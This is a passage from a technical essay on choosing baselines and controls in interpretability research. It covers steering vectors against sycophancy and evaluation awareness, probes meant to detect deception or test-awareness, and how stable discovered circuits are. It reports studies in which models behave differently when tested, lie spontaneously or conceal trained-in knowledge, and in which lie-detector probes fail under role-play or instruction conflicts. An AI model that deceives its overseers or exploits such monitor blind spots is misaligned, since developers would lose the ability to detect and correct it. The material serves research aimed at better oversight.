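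*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared three kinds of control for a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Luo, Liang and Xuan adjusted each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral text by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They did not match the vectors by length because two vectors of equal length can change the output by very different amounts.

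When steering is weak, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions grows with the square of the steering strength. If an evaluation vector produces a divergence of 0.10 and a control of the same length produces only 0.02, a researcher would have to multiply the control by √5, or about 2.2, to match them. An audit that matched only the lengths would underestimate the effect that an arbitrary disturbance with a divergence of 0.10 can have.

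The sycophancy vector shifted the logit difference between two answers by an average of 4.23. The table compares this shift with those of 320 controls of each kind. The p-values account for the three comparisons, and Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 in advance.

| Control | Effect that 5% of controls exceed | Controls that beat 4.23 | p-value | Spread of cosine similarity with the vector |
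|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Random mix of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 |

The vector passed against two kinds of control and narrowly failed against the third. It could not have passed in a first run with 100 controls of each kind, because the lowest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

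The random directions had a mean effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the sycophancy vector's, so steering this model shifted the answers one way regardless of what the vector represented.

Random directions are a weak control because almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to any given vector. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, their cosine similarity to it typically has a magnitude of about 1/√5,000, or 0.014. A larger effect than random directions produce shows that direction matters, but not that this particular direction is necessary. Luo and colleagues found that vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the sycophancy vector had 73% of its effect on average. If evaluation vectors behave similarly, a bookshelf vector that happens to overlap modestly with one could have much of the same effect.

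Sign-randomised controls have the opposite problem, since they can retain much of the original vector. Suppose two pairs have differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1), which average to a steering vector of (4, 0). Flipping the sign of each difference at random before averaging gives four equally likely results: (4, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−4, 0). Half of these controls are either the steering vector itself or its exact reverse.

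More pairs don't necessarily fix this. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of the average difference, the spread of the controls' cosine similarities with the original vector is approximately

A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) / (root mean square of the length of dᵢ).

The number of pairs cancels out of this formula. A is high when each pair's difference lies mostly along the average, as researchers hope it will in a good contrast. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61, and a quarter of the sign-randomised controls had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it. The four controls that beat the vector had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were nearly copies of it. Luo and colleagues kept the failed result because they had fixed the rules in advance, but they recommend publishing these similarities next to the p-value.

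Sign randomisation would be useless as a control for some of Anthropic's contrasts. Testing vs. Conversation consists of a single pair, so randomising its sign gives either the same vector or its reverse. The method could work for the Evaluation Awareness vectors, which average over many prompts.

The size of a control's effect also depends on the test. In a rerun of the grader experiment, posted in a comment on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a Gaussian control barely changed scores on a personality test, with agreeableness going from 77 to 78 and power-seeking from 19 to 24. But a random vector had a large effect in the earlier workplace scenario about leaking secrets. Researchers therefore can't assume that a control validated on one test will be harmless on another.

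### What beating a control leaves open

A steering vector can easily outperform noise and still control something other than what its label suggests. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour in a given situation is taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. They then changed which letter stood for which answer but kept the same vectors.

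Suppose a vector is meant to steer from "taboo" towards "expected", and "expected" moves from option C to option A. The vector should now favour A if it represents the meaning, but still favour C if it represents the letter. The researchers subtracted the average effect of five Gaussian control vectors of the same length and averaged the results over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Answers assigned to A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
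|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the vectors outperformed noise by a wide margin and appeared to control judgements about social norms. When the letters were changed, the shift followed the old letter more than the meaning in every case. The part of each vector that lay along directions affecting the choice of letter made up 15% of its squared length but carried 96% of the letter effect.

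The result did not hold on another set of questions, about social behaviour, where the vectors followed the meaning. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the vectors followed the answer letter in three of the four models and the meaning in Qwen. Anthropic's evaluation vectors don't come from lettered answers, so this confound probably doesn't affect them. But the study shows that comparing a vector with noise reveals little about what the vector means.

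Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy on two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector strongly affected multiple-choice answers but had no clear effect on free text. The sycophancy vector made free text more sycophantic but did not raise the multiple-choice score. A vector that passes its controls in one format therefore needs separate controls in the other, and an audit of free-running agents can't rely on multiple-choice results.

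To test what their vectors meant, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite towards correcting users who had stated something false, then applied the same vectors when the user was right. They scored each model in two ways. Steering increased support for the truth in all four results when the user was wrong, but reduced it in three of the four when the user was right. Those vectors seem to have made the models disagree with users whether or not the users were right. Comparing them with random vectors would not have revealed this.

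A similar check would help explain the Opus 4.6 result. Auditors could subtract the Testing vs. Conversation vector while the model handles odd but harmless instructions it sometimes declines. If it became more willing to follow those too, the rise in misuse would look more like a general increase in compliance than behaviour the model had been hiding from testers.

Researchers could also use a control that differs from the evaluation contrast in one respect. For example, they could replace "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with "undergoing repairs via a scheduled conversation" and leave the other sentence unchanged. Subtracting this vector would still push the model towards an ordinary conversation but would not directly target the idea of a test. If misuse rose as much as before, evaluation awareness would be an unlikely cause.

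| Control | What a larger effect from the evaluation vector suggests | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The direction of the push matters | Most meaningful directions might do the same |
| Random features | An arbitrary feature from the model would not be enough | The way researchers built the vector might matter |
| Unrelated contrasts | An arbitrary difference between sentences would not be enough | The two sides might differ in more than testing |
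| Sign-randomised pairs | The consistent difference between the two sides matters | That difference might not be testing |
| Contrast with only the idea of testing replaced | The idea of testing itself matters | Suspicion might also protect the model in real use |

### A model whose deployed behaviour is known

None of these controls show whether the steered model behaves as it would in deployment. For a commercial model under audit, developers don't yet know what that behaviour is. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) avoids this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment. Part of the training used documents that described the model as adding type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. The researchers found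 that a steering vector could suppress the model's evaluation awareness and make it act during evaluations as if it were deployed.

Researchers who know how the model behaves in deployment can detect steering that goes too far. Suppose the model uses type hints in 80% of evaluation tasks and 10% of deployment tasks. A vector that lowers the evaluation rate to 12% nearly matches deployment behaviour. One that lowers it to 1% overshoots, so it must be doing something besides removing evaluation awareness. In an ordinary audit, where nobody knows the 10% figure, the second vector would look better because it had the larger effect.

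Researchers could also use such a model to test control vectors. A vector built from a sentence about bookshelves should leave the rate of type hints at about 80%. If vectors built from many unrelated contrasts also lowered the rate to 12%, the evaluation vector's success would be weak evidence that it works by suppressing evaluation awareness.

Researchers deliberately trained in the coding habit, and it is much simpler than a disposition to deceive or blackmail, so a vector that reveals it may not reveal behaviour that a model developed on its own. A vector that works in one model may also fail in another. Anthropic took the prompts for its Evaluation Awareness vectors from this study, and in the Opus 4.6 audits those vectors had much less effect than the Testing vs. Conversation vector. They may have failed to suppress awareness in Claude, since they reduced its remarks about testing by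 less. Alternatively, awareness may have little effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour, and the Testing vs. Conversation vector may have raised misuse for some other reason.

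## Choosing comparison examples for deception and evaluation-awareness probes

Steering changes a model's activations, while a probe only reads them. A developer could run a probe on every conversation and send someone an alert when the model seems to be lying. To train it, an analyst collects activations from two sets of examples, such as lies and honest answers, and fits a weight for each coordinate. The most common kind of probe, logistic regression, gives an activation h the probability

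p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The fitting makes p high for the lies and low for the honest answers, which are the baseline, and it can use any consistent difference between the two.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the prompt told the model to lie, and the second is 1 if the answer is false. An analyst trains a probe on lies the model told when instructed to lie, (1, 1), and honest answers it gave when instructed to be honest, (0, 0). Either coordinate separates these sets. If the probe weights them equally, a lie the prompt didn't ask for, (0, 1), gets the same score as a truthful answer from a model that ignored an instruction to lie, (1, 0). Adding both cases to the training data, correctly labelled, would leave the second coordinate as the only one that separates lies from honest answers.

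### Probes trained on instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used recipe for training deception probes. The analyst tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserts the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The analyst trains the probe on all but the last five tokens of the reply, so the training data includes "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. Because the reply text is identical in both sets, the instruction can separate them but the falsity of the statement can't.

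Researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and measured each one's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers above lies. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation between probes, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. On lies told under pressure, the default pair scored 0.374 and a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

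Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and advise developers to match probes to the kinds of deception they worry about. The inference is doubtful, since the choice of instruction pair would matter just as much if the probes were detecting the instruction itself. The advice is more plausible, but its benefit is hard to estimate. Choosing the best deception-specific pair for each of ten test sets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test results. A single pair chosen in advance for all ten sets averaged 0.721.

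### Lie detectors and role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes, and a chat-format version of one of them, on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 questions twice, once truthfully as a helpful assistant and once falsely in character. The paper counts the false answers as lies because they contradict what the assistant normally asserts, and because users receive the same misinformation whatever the model's reason.

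In the first test, each answer kept its own system prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character. In the second, both answers appeared under the character's prompt. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the true answer breaks a formatting instruction. For example, the model is told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". All figures are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

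| What the probe's training compared | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same facts after "honest" and "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| The same facts after "honest" and "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
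| Honest and deceptive characters in short scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

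Most of the older probes did well until both answers had the same prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually rated the character's falsehood as more honest than the truth. The two probes that contrasted "honest" instructions with "dishonest" or "untruthful" ones were trained on almost the same data but scored 0.438 and 0.824, so the fitting method and the layer matter as well as the contrast.

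The last column suggests that many of these probes were detecting obedience rather than honesty. The two go together in most training data because a model normally obeys its instructions and tells the truth. Under a character's prompt, the truthful answer is out of character, so giving it means disobeying the instructions. The true answer also becomes the less likely one. As a check, the researchers put both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt instead, and the "Did you lie?" probe's score rose to 0.991. Inserting text that the model wouldn't have written in that context is therefore not enough to explain the failure.

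Their own probe combines the true and false statements in the table's second row with questions that come with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt might instruct the model to answer "No" to everything, and the question might be whether oxygen has the symbol O. The model would have to disobey the instruction to give the honest answer, "Yes". Adding these questions, with the same two topics as before, raised the score under the character's prompt from 0.885 to 0.975.

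The perfect score in the last column is weak evidence because the researchers designed the training data so that the probe would pass that kind of test. The results on characters are stronger evidence, and they held up on two Gemma models, where the average never fell below 0.900. The probe was weaker on some fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.693 for a British wizard in Gemma 3.

The older probes were less consistent across models. The chat-format probe that was stable in Llama scored 0.215 under the character's prompt in Gemma 4. In the same model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two others, but only 0.171 under the character's prompt. Some further difference must be causing this low score, and nobody has identified it.

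### Lies without an instruction

The lies that matter most for safety are those a model tells without being instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these spontaneous lies with instructed ones in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed set, the prompt gave the model a fact and an instruction to answer a question honestly or deceptively. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to do so. For example, the model compiled a factory's safety logs and learned that reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. Another language model judged which answers were deceptive.

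| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The probe trained on instructed lies transferred fairly well to spontaneous ones when it only had to separate lies from honest answers. When it also had to classify the type of lie, it identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, and labelled nearly all honest answers correctly. A probe trained on spontaneous lies did much better when tested on instructed ones, identifying 100% of fabrications and 92% of omissions.

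Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels make a probe less likely to rely on features of the setting. A simpler possible explanation is the choice of negatives. In the spontaneous set, the lies and the honest answers both follow prompts that contain a temptation but no instruction, so a probe can't separate them by detecting an instruction. A probe trained on this set scored only 0.530 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered.

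Luikham also compared the deception directions from the two sets, computed in the same way as steering vectors. Their cosine similarity was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. Removing the direction that distinguishes the instructed setting from the spontaneous one made the deception directions more similar, as one would expect if each mixed deception with its setting. For instance, (3, 2) and (3, −2) have a cosine similarity of 0.38, but become identical when the second coordinate is removed. The results come from one model and artificial scenarios.

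Training a probe on more varied lies doesn't necessarily improve it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture, and tested them on four other sets. The best type of lie to train on depended on the test set and the layer, and the full mixture was never best.

In one test, the lies were denials of hazardous knowledge the model had, and most probes trained on other data scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Probes trained on part of the same test set reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies. One possible reason for the reversal is that a denial resembles a refusal. A probe that partly measures obedience would then rate the denial as honest and the admission as a lie.

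### The text that sets the alarm threshold

Using a probe as an alarm requires a threshold, unlike computing its AUROC. An analyst can run the probe on ordinary conversations, assume the model is honest in them, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. These conversations act as a second baseline, and they can make a probe fail even when its training examples are well chosen.

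Suppose an analyst uses only factual answers as the ordinary text and sets the probe's threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. If 15% of fiction exceeds the threshold and a fifth of real conversations are fiction, the false-alarm rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%, almost four times the rate the analyst intended. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes trained on instructions often flag fiction and role-play.

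*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows how much the threshold can matter. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

Reporting only the share of lies caught can hide a useless probe. If a probe catches a share r of lies and flags a share f of honest answers, its AUROC is at least r(1 − f). In one test by Moustafa and colleagues, a probe caught 76% of lies with an AUROC of 0.31, so it must have flagged at least about 59% of honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues used a default threshold of 0.5 and left controlling false alarms to future work.

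### What evaluation-awareness probes detect

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built an evaluation-awareness probe for Llama 3.3 70B. They used multiple-choice questions about whether the model was being evaluated and compared activations at "yes" and "no" answers. The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. But a probe built from "yes" and "no" without the questions reached 0.682, which kept more than half of the full probe's improvement over chance (0.5).

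This probe classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception tests as test-like, using a threshold set on one dataset and reused on the others. It also misclassified some real user requests that looked like benchmark maths problems. It may therefore have been responding to format, since benchmark questions tend to be more rigidly structured than real requests.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated evaluation awareness from format sensitivity by rewriting real user requests as benchmark questions. A standard probe for Llama 3.1 8B was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests. A matched probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt in the table, so format no longer predicted the label.

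| Prompts | Called "evaluation" by the standard probe | By the matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same kind of requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Devbunova matched length between the two training sets, so length doesn't explain the standard probe's errors. Formal wording doesn't explain them either, because the probe almost never classified requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone but without the benchmark structure. An early version of the rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing those answers raised the error from 55–70% to about 94%.

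The matched probe's success is harder to interpret. An opening line of everyday dialogue contains no obvious sign of a test, so a probe that labels all such lines "evaluation" may be detecting the dataset they came from. One language model wrote all the rewritten requests, and the probe may have learned that model's style. Testing on a different dialogue benchmark and on rewrites by another model would help rule out these explanations.

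Models also rely on format when asked directly whether a conversation is a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 open models classify conversations as evaluation or deployment. The best AUROC was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but only 0.622 on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. Their probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded prompts that sharply lowered one model's accuracy, which is evidence that the probes detect more than surface wording. However, rewording a prompt usually leaves its subject unchanged, so the probes could still have relied on topics common in test prompts.

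Larger models may use different cues. Singh and Chaudhary also asked six models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters to explain their classifications. In models below 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while reasoning about the prompt's purpose and memories of particular benchmarks made up about 35%. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and the largest models in the study are small by current standards. Still, the trend suggests that matching format matters most for small models, and that probes for larger ones also need negatives that aren't tests but look like a familiar benchmark or invite suspicion.

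### Choosing the negatives

Before training a probe, analysts should list what else could separate their two sets, build a matched set for each rival explanation, and test the probe on all of them. For a deception probe, the list might look like this:

| What the probe might read instead | Matched set |
|---|---|
| An instruction to lie | Lies and honest answers to prompts that give a reason to lie but no instruction |
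| Role-play | True and false answers from the same character |
| Disobedience | Prompts for which the true answer breaks an instruction |
| An unlikely answer | A game that rewards wrong answers, so that the false answer is the likelier one |
| Falsity | Sincere mistakes, labelled honest |
| The subject of the question | Similar questions that the model has no reason to lie about |

Cooney and colleagues built a set of the last kind. They trained a model to hide that it knew the user's gender, then asked it whether it knew the user's age. These tests often leave out sincere mistakes. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly, as did Cooney and colleagues when they prompted models to lie. A detector of false statements would do as well on these questions as a detector of lies.

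Analysts also have to decide in advance how to label role-play. If they want to protect users from misinformation, they would label the claims a model makes while playing a flat-earther as lies, as von Klinski and colleagues do. If they are looking for a model that deceives its developers, they would include harmless role-play among the negative examples to avoid false alarms.

Some matched sets can go into the training data, but others should stay out entirely. Holding out only some examples from each set isn't enough, because the probe could still learn each set's quirks, as Devbunova's matched probe may have done. Analysts should also report results for each set separately, because in an average, good results on easy sets could hide an AUROC below 0.5 on another.

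### Whether it matters what a probe reads

A developer might object that a probe only has to work in deployment. If every deceptive answer in deployment also has some other feature, a probe that detects that feature will catch the deception.

Cooney and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe that detects general misbehaviour can be good enough for the weak hope. But under the strong hope, a developer might want to claim with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, and a feature that only tends to accompany lying can't support that claim.

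Even the weak hope depends on the feature still accompanying deception in deployment. This is hard to check because nobody has a labelled collection of serious deception by deployed models. The closest substitutes suggest that the link is unreliable. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they knew about the behaviour. Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, although it had an advantage because the models were selected for having beliefs that could be read from that reasoning.

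The objection is even weaker when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 73.2% of these with 1% false alarms. Among a million answers, it would flag about 73 lies and 9,999 honest answers. A developer could still use it to choose which answers to examine more closely. But if the probe flagged nothing, the developer would need to know what it detects before treating that as evidence of honesty.

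## Measuring how far a finding depends on its baseline

A lie detector can do well with one set of comparison examples and worse than chance with another. An analyst who has tried only one baseline doesn't know whether a finding would also change with another.

Social scientists face a similar problem when they decide how to treat outliers or which variables to control for. Many now use multiverse analysis, which *IPMAN* (2026) defines as testing one hypothesis with every justifiable way of processing and analysing the data. Interpretability researchers can likewise test a finding with every justifiable baseline.

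### A procedure for every method

1. State the claim together with its contrast. "This head matters for refusal" is too vague to test, but "this head helps the model tell 'her door' from 'my door'" indicates which prompts to compare.
2. List the acceptable baselines, with a reason for each, before running any of them.
3. Run them all on the same model and prompts, with the same measure of the output.
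4. Report the smallest and largest results, any change of sign, how well the rankings agree, and how far the selected components overlap.
5. Keep only the claim that holds for every baseline on the list.

| Method | What to vary | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Shapley values | Reference input or dataset | Scores and ranks of the features |
| Activation patching | Counterfactual prompt or noise | Recovery and ranks of the components |
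| Circuit tests | Replacement values | Faithfulness and the components selected |
| Steering vectors | Negative prompts | Similarity of the vectors and their effects on behaviour |
| Probes | Negative examples | AUROC on each test set |

Analysts need to list the baselines before they see the results, because afterwards they can drop the baselines that gave awkward ones. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* describes "robustness footnotes" in social science papers, where researchers mention a few other models and inevitably report that these show the same results. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, give guidance on preregistering analysis options and judging whether they are defensible and equivalent.

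In *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) distinguish between options that are equivalent in principle, options that are not, and options whose equivalence is uncertain. Two random samples of harmless questions about locks are equivalent baselines, so any difference between their results is noise. A mask token and a row of zeros are not equivalent for a model trained with masks, so the analyst should leave out the zeros. When equivalence is uncertain, Del Giudice and Gangestad advise running the analysis but treating it as exploratory.

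A baseline must also change what the claim is about. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, has corruptions for finding circuits, which change the right answer, and others for testing whether a circuit survives superficial edits, which preserve it. A paraphrase doesn't work as the corrupted prompt when searching for a circuit, because the clean and corrupted runs then give the same answer and there is no difference to explain.

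The two-feature filter shows how the last step works. With the three baselines used for integrated gradients, the educational framing scored −0.5, −1 and 0, and the dangerous subject scored +0.5, 0 and 0. All three baselines support the claim that the framing never raised the harm score, but only the second supports the claim that the framing matters more than the subject. With the other two, the framing and the subject have scores of equal size.

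If a claim states which contrast it is about, it only has to hold for baselines that make that contrast. For example, the claim "adding the framing gets a blocked request through" only has to be tested against the same request without the framing. One valid baseline is therefore enough to show that a weakness exists, but a claim that there is no weakness has to hold for every valid baseline.

### Two lists of ten heads

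Suppose an analyst looks for attention heads involved in refusal in a model with 144 heads. Patching with a counterfactual prompt gives a list of ten heads, patching with noise gives another ten, and six heads are on both lists. The Jaccard overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either:

6 / (10 + 10 − 6) = 6/14 = 0.43.

Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from 144 would share 10 × 10 / 144, or about 0.7, heads on average, and would share six or more about four times in a million. The overlap is therefore far above chance. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for neurons and reports overlaps of 38% to 90% between sets of 50, where random selection would give less than 0.03%.

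The analyst should also decide in advance how many top-ranked connections to compare, because the choice of cut-off could make the same circuits look similar or different. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares circuits in three models before and after instruction tuning. The Jaccard overlap was 0.67 in all three models for the top ten connections, but only 0.35 to 0.47 for the top 1,000.

Overlap alone doesn't show whether the shared heads do the same thing. These are invented recoveries for the six:

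| Head | Counterfactual prompt | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 8% |
| C | 22% | 18% |
| D | 16% | 14% |
| E | 12% | −10% |
| F | 10% | 6% |

Head E counts towards the overlap although it helps restore the refusal with one baseline and works against it with the other. To measure rank agreement, the analyst can use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If d is the difference between a head's two ranks and n is the number of heads,

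ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77.

This figure leaves out the eight heads that are on only one list, so the analyst should also compute it for all 144.

The results support the claim that five heads helped restore the refusal with both baselines. They don't support calling either list of ten heads the refusal circuit, because the other baseline gives a different ten. They also don't support calling the six shared heads the circuit, since nobody has tested whether those six can produce a refusal without the others. Nor do they show that the two baselines reveal different mechanisms, because the four heads found on only one list might have ranked eleventh to fourteenth with the other baseline.

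### Baseline dependence and sampling noise

The lists might also have differed if the analyst had kept the same baseline but drawn new prompts. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) measured both kinds of instability in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They call changes from resampling the data "variance" and stability under changes in the analyst's choices "robustness".

They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for the indirect-object task, the later-year task, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They varied the prompts by bootstrapping (drawing from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others drop out), by generating new datasets, and by paraphrasing. Circuit error is how often the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

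| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows are not fully comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb task, on which the Llama circuits did very badly. Without that task, the overlaps average 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the errors average 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15. Excluding it removes most of paraphrasing's advantage in error over new datasets.

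The bootstrap result may also reflect the original dataset more than the resampling. On the indirect-object task, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuit had an error of 0.69 on the original dataset without resampling, compared with an average of 0.22 on new datasets.

Even so, an overlap of 0.43 with the baseline held fixed is a warning about the two lists of heads, which had the same overlap with different baselines. (The comparison is rough, since Méloux and colleagues selected connections rather than heads.)

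They also changed the replacement values, using activations from a corrupted prompt, a mean over prompts, or a separate mean for each token position. The effect of this change can be compared directly with sampling noise. The next table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Llama.

| Task | Average overlap, same baseline and bootstrapped prompts | Overlap between different baselines |
|---|---|---|
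| Later year | 0.33 | Corrupted prompt and mean: 0.57; mean and positional mean: 0.30 |
| Indirect object | 0.34 | Corrupted prompt and positional mean: 0.18; mean and positional mean: 0.18 |
| Verb agreement | 0.69 | Corrupted prompt and mean: 0.96; corrupted prompt and positional mean: 0.81 |

The indirect-object task was the only one where changing the baseline gave a clearly lower overlap than resampling did. But the resampled overlaps on that task have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so 0.18 is not unusual. These results therefore don't show that the choice of baseline affected the circuits more than the choice of prompts did, but they don't rule it out either, because they include only one circuit for each baseline.

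The 0.57 in the first row also shows that a difference in size alone can lower Jaccard overlap. The two circuits had 16 and 28 connections, so an overlap of 0.57 means the larger one contained all of the smaller one. Reporting recall, the share of one circuit's connections that the other contains, would make this clear.

Méloux and colleagues also used noisy token embeddings as the baseline in GPT-2 small, at nine noise strengths from 0.01 to 5. Stronger noise generally lowered the overlap and raised the error. Above 0.5, the circuits became more stable again but reproduced the model's answers poorly, so a high overlap can mean the method fails the same way each time. The circuits varied most, relative to the average, at a strength of about 0.2, where the error was still fairly low. The researchers suggest this strength as a starting point for stress tests of GPT-2 small.

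One experiment varied several settings at once, including the data, the scoring method and the replacement values, and produced 330 circuits in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible connections appeared in any of these circuits. Of those 464, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common one appeared in 91.5%. Reporting how often each connection appears is more useful than listing only the connections that every circuit shares, because adding baselines can shrink that list but never lengthen it.

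An analyst can separate the effect of the baseline from noise in the search by repeating the search several times with each baseline. If the overlap averages 0.70 between repeats with the same baseline and 0.43 between baselines, the baseline matters. If the average between repeats is instead 0.45, most of the disagreement between baselines is probably noise.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used a similar design to study resampling. It drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared all six pairs of the resulting circuits. It found that better scoring can reduce the variation between circuits. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient, even if most of the change happens on a short stretch of the path. The paper's method instead weights each gradient by the change at that step, and its circuits overlapped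 across prompt sets at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

Better scoring didn't remove the effect of wording. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual verb-agreement prompts formed two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template. In one case, a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs made singular verbs more likely when it was patched into a different prompt from the one it was found on. The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing could hide such differences, because each of their circuits averages over a whole dataset. Analysts should therefore compare baselines separately for each template.

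### Different components, same function

A model may be doing the same computation even when a difference in components exceeds the noise. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model continues a sequence it has already seen. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

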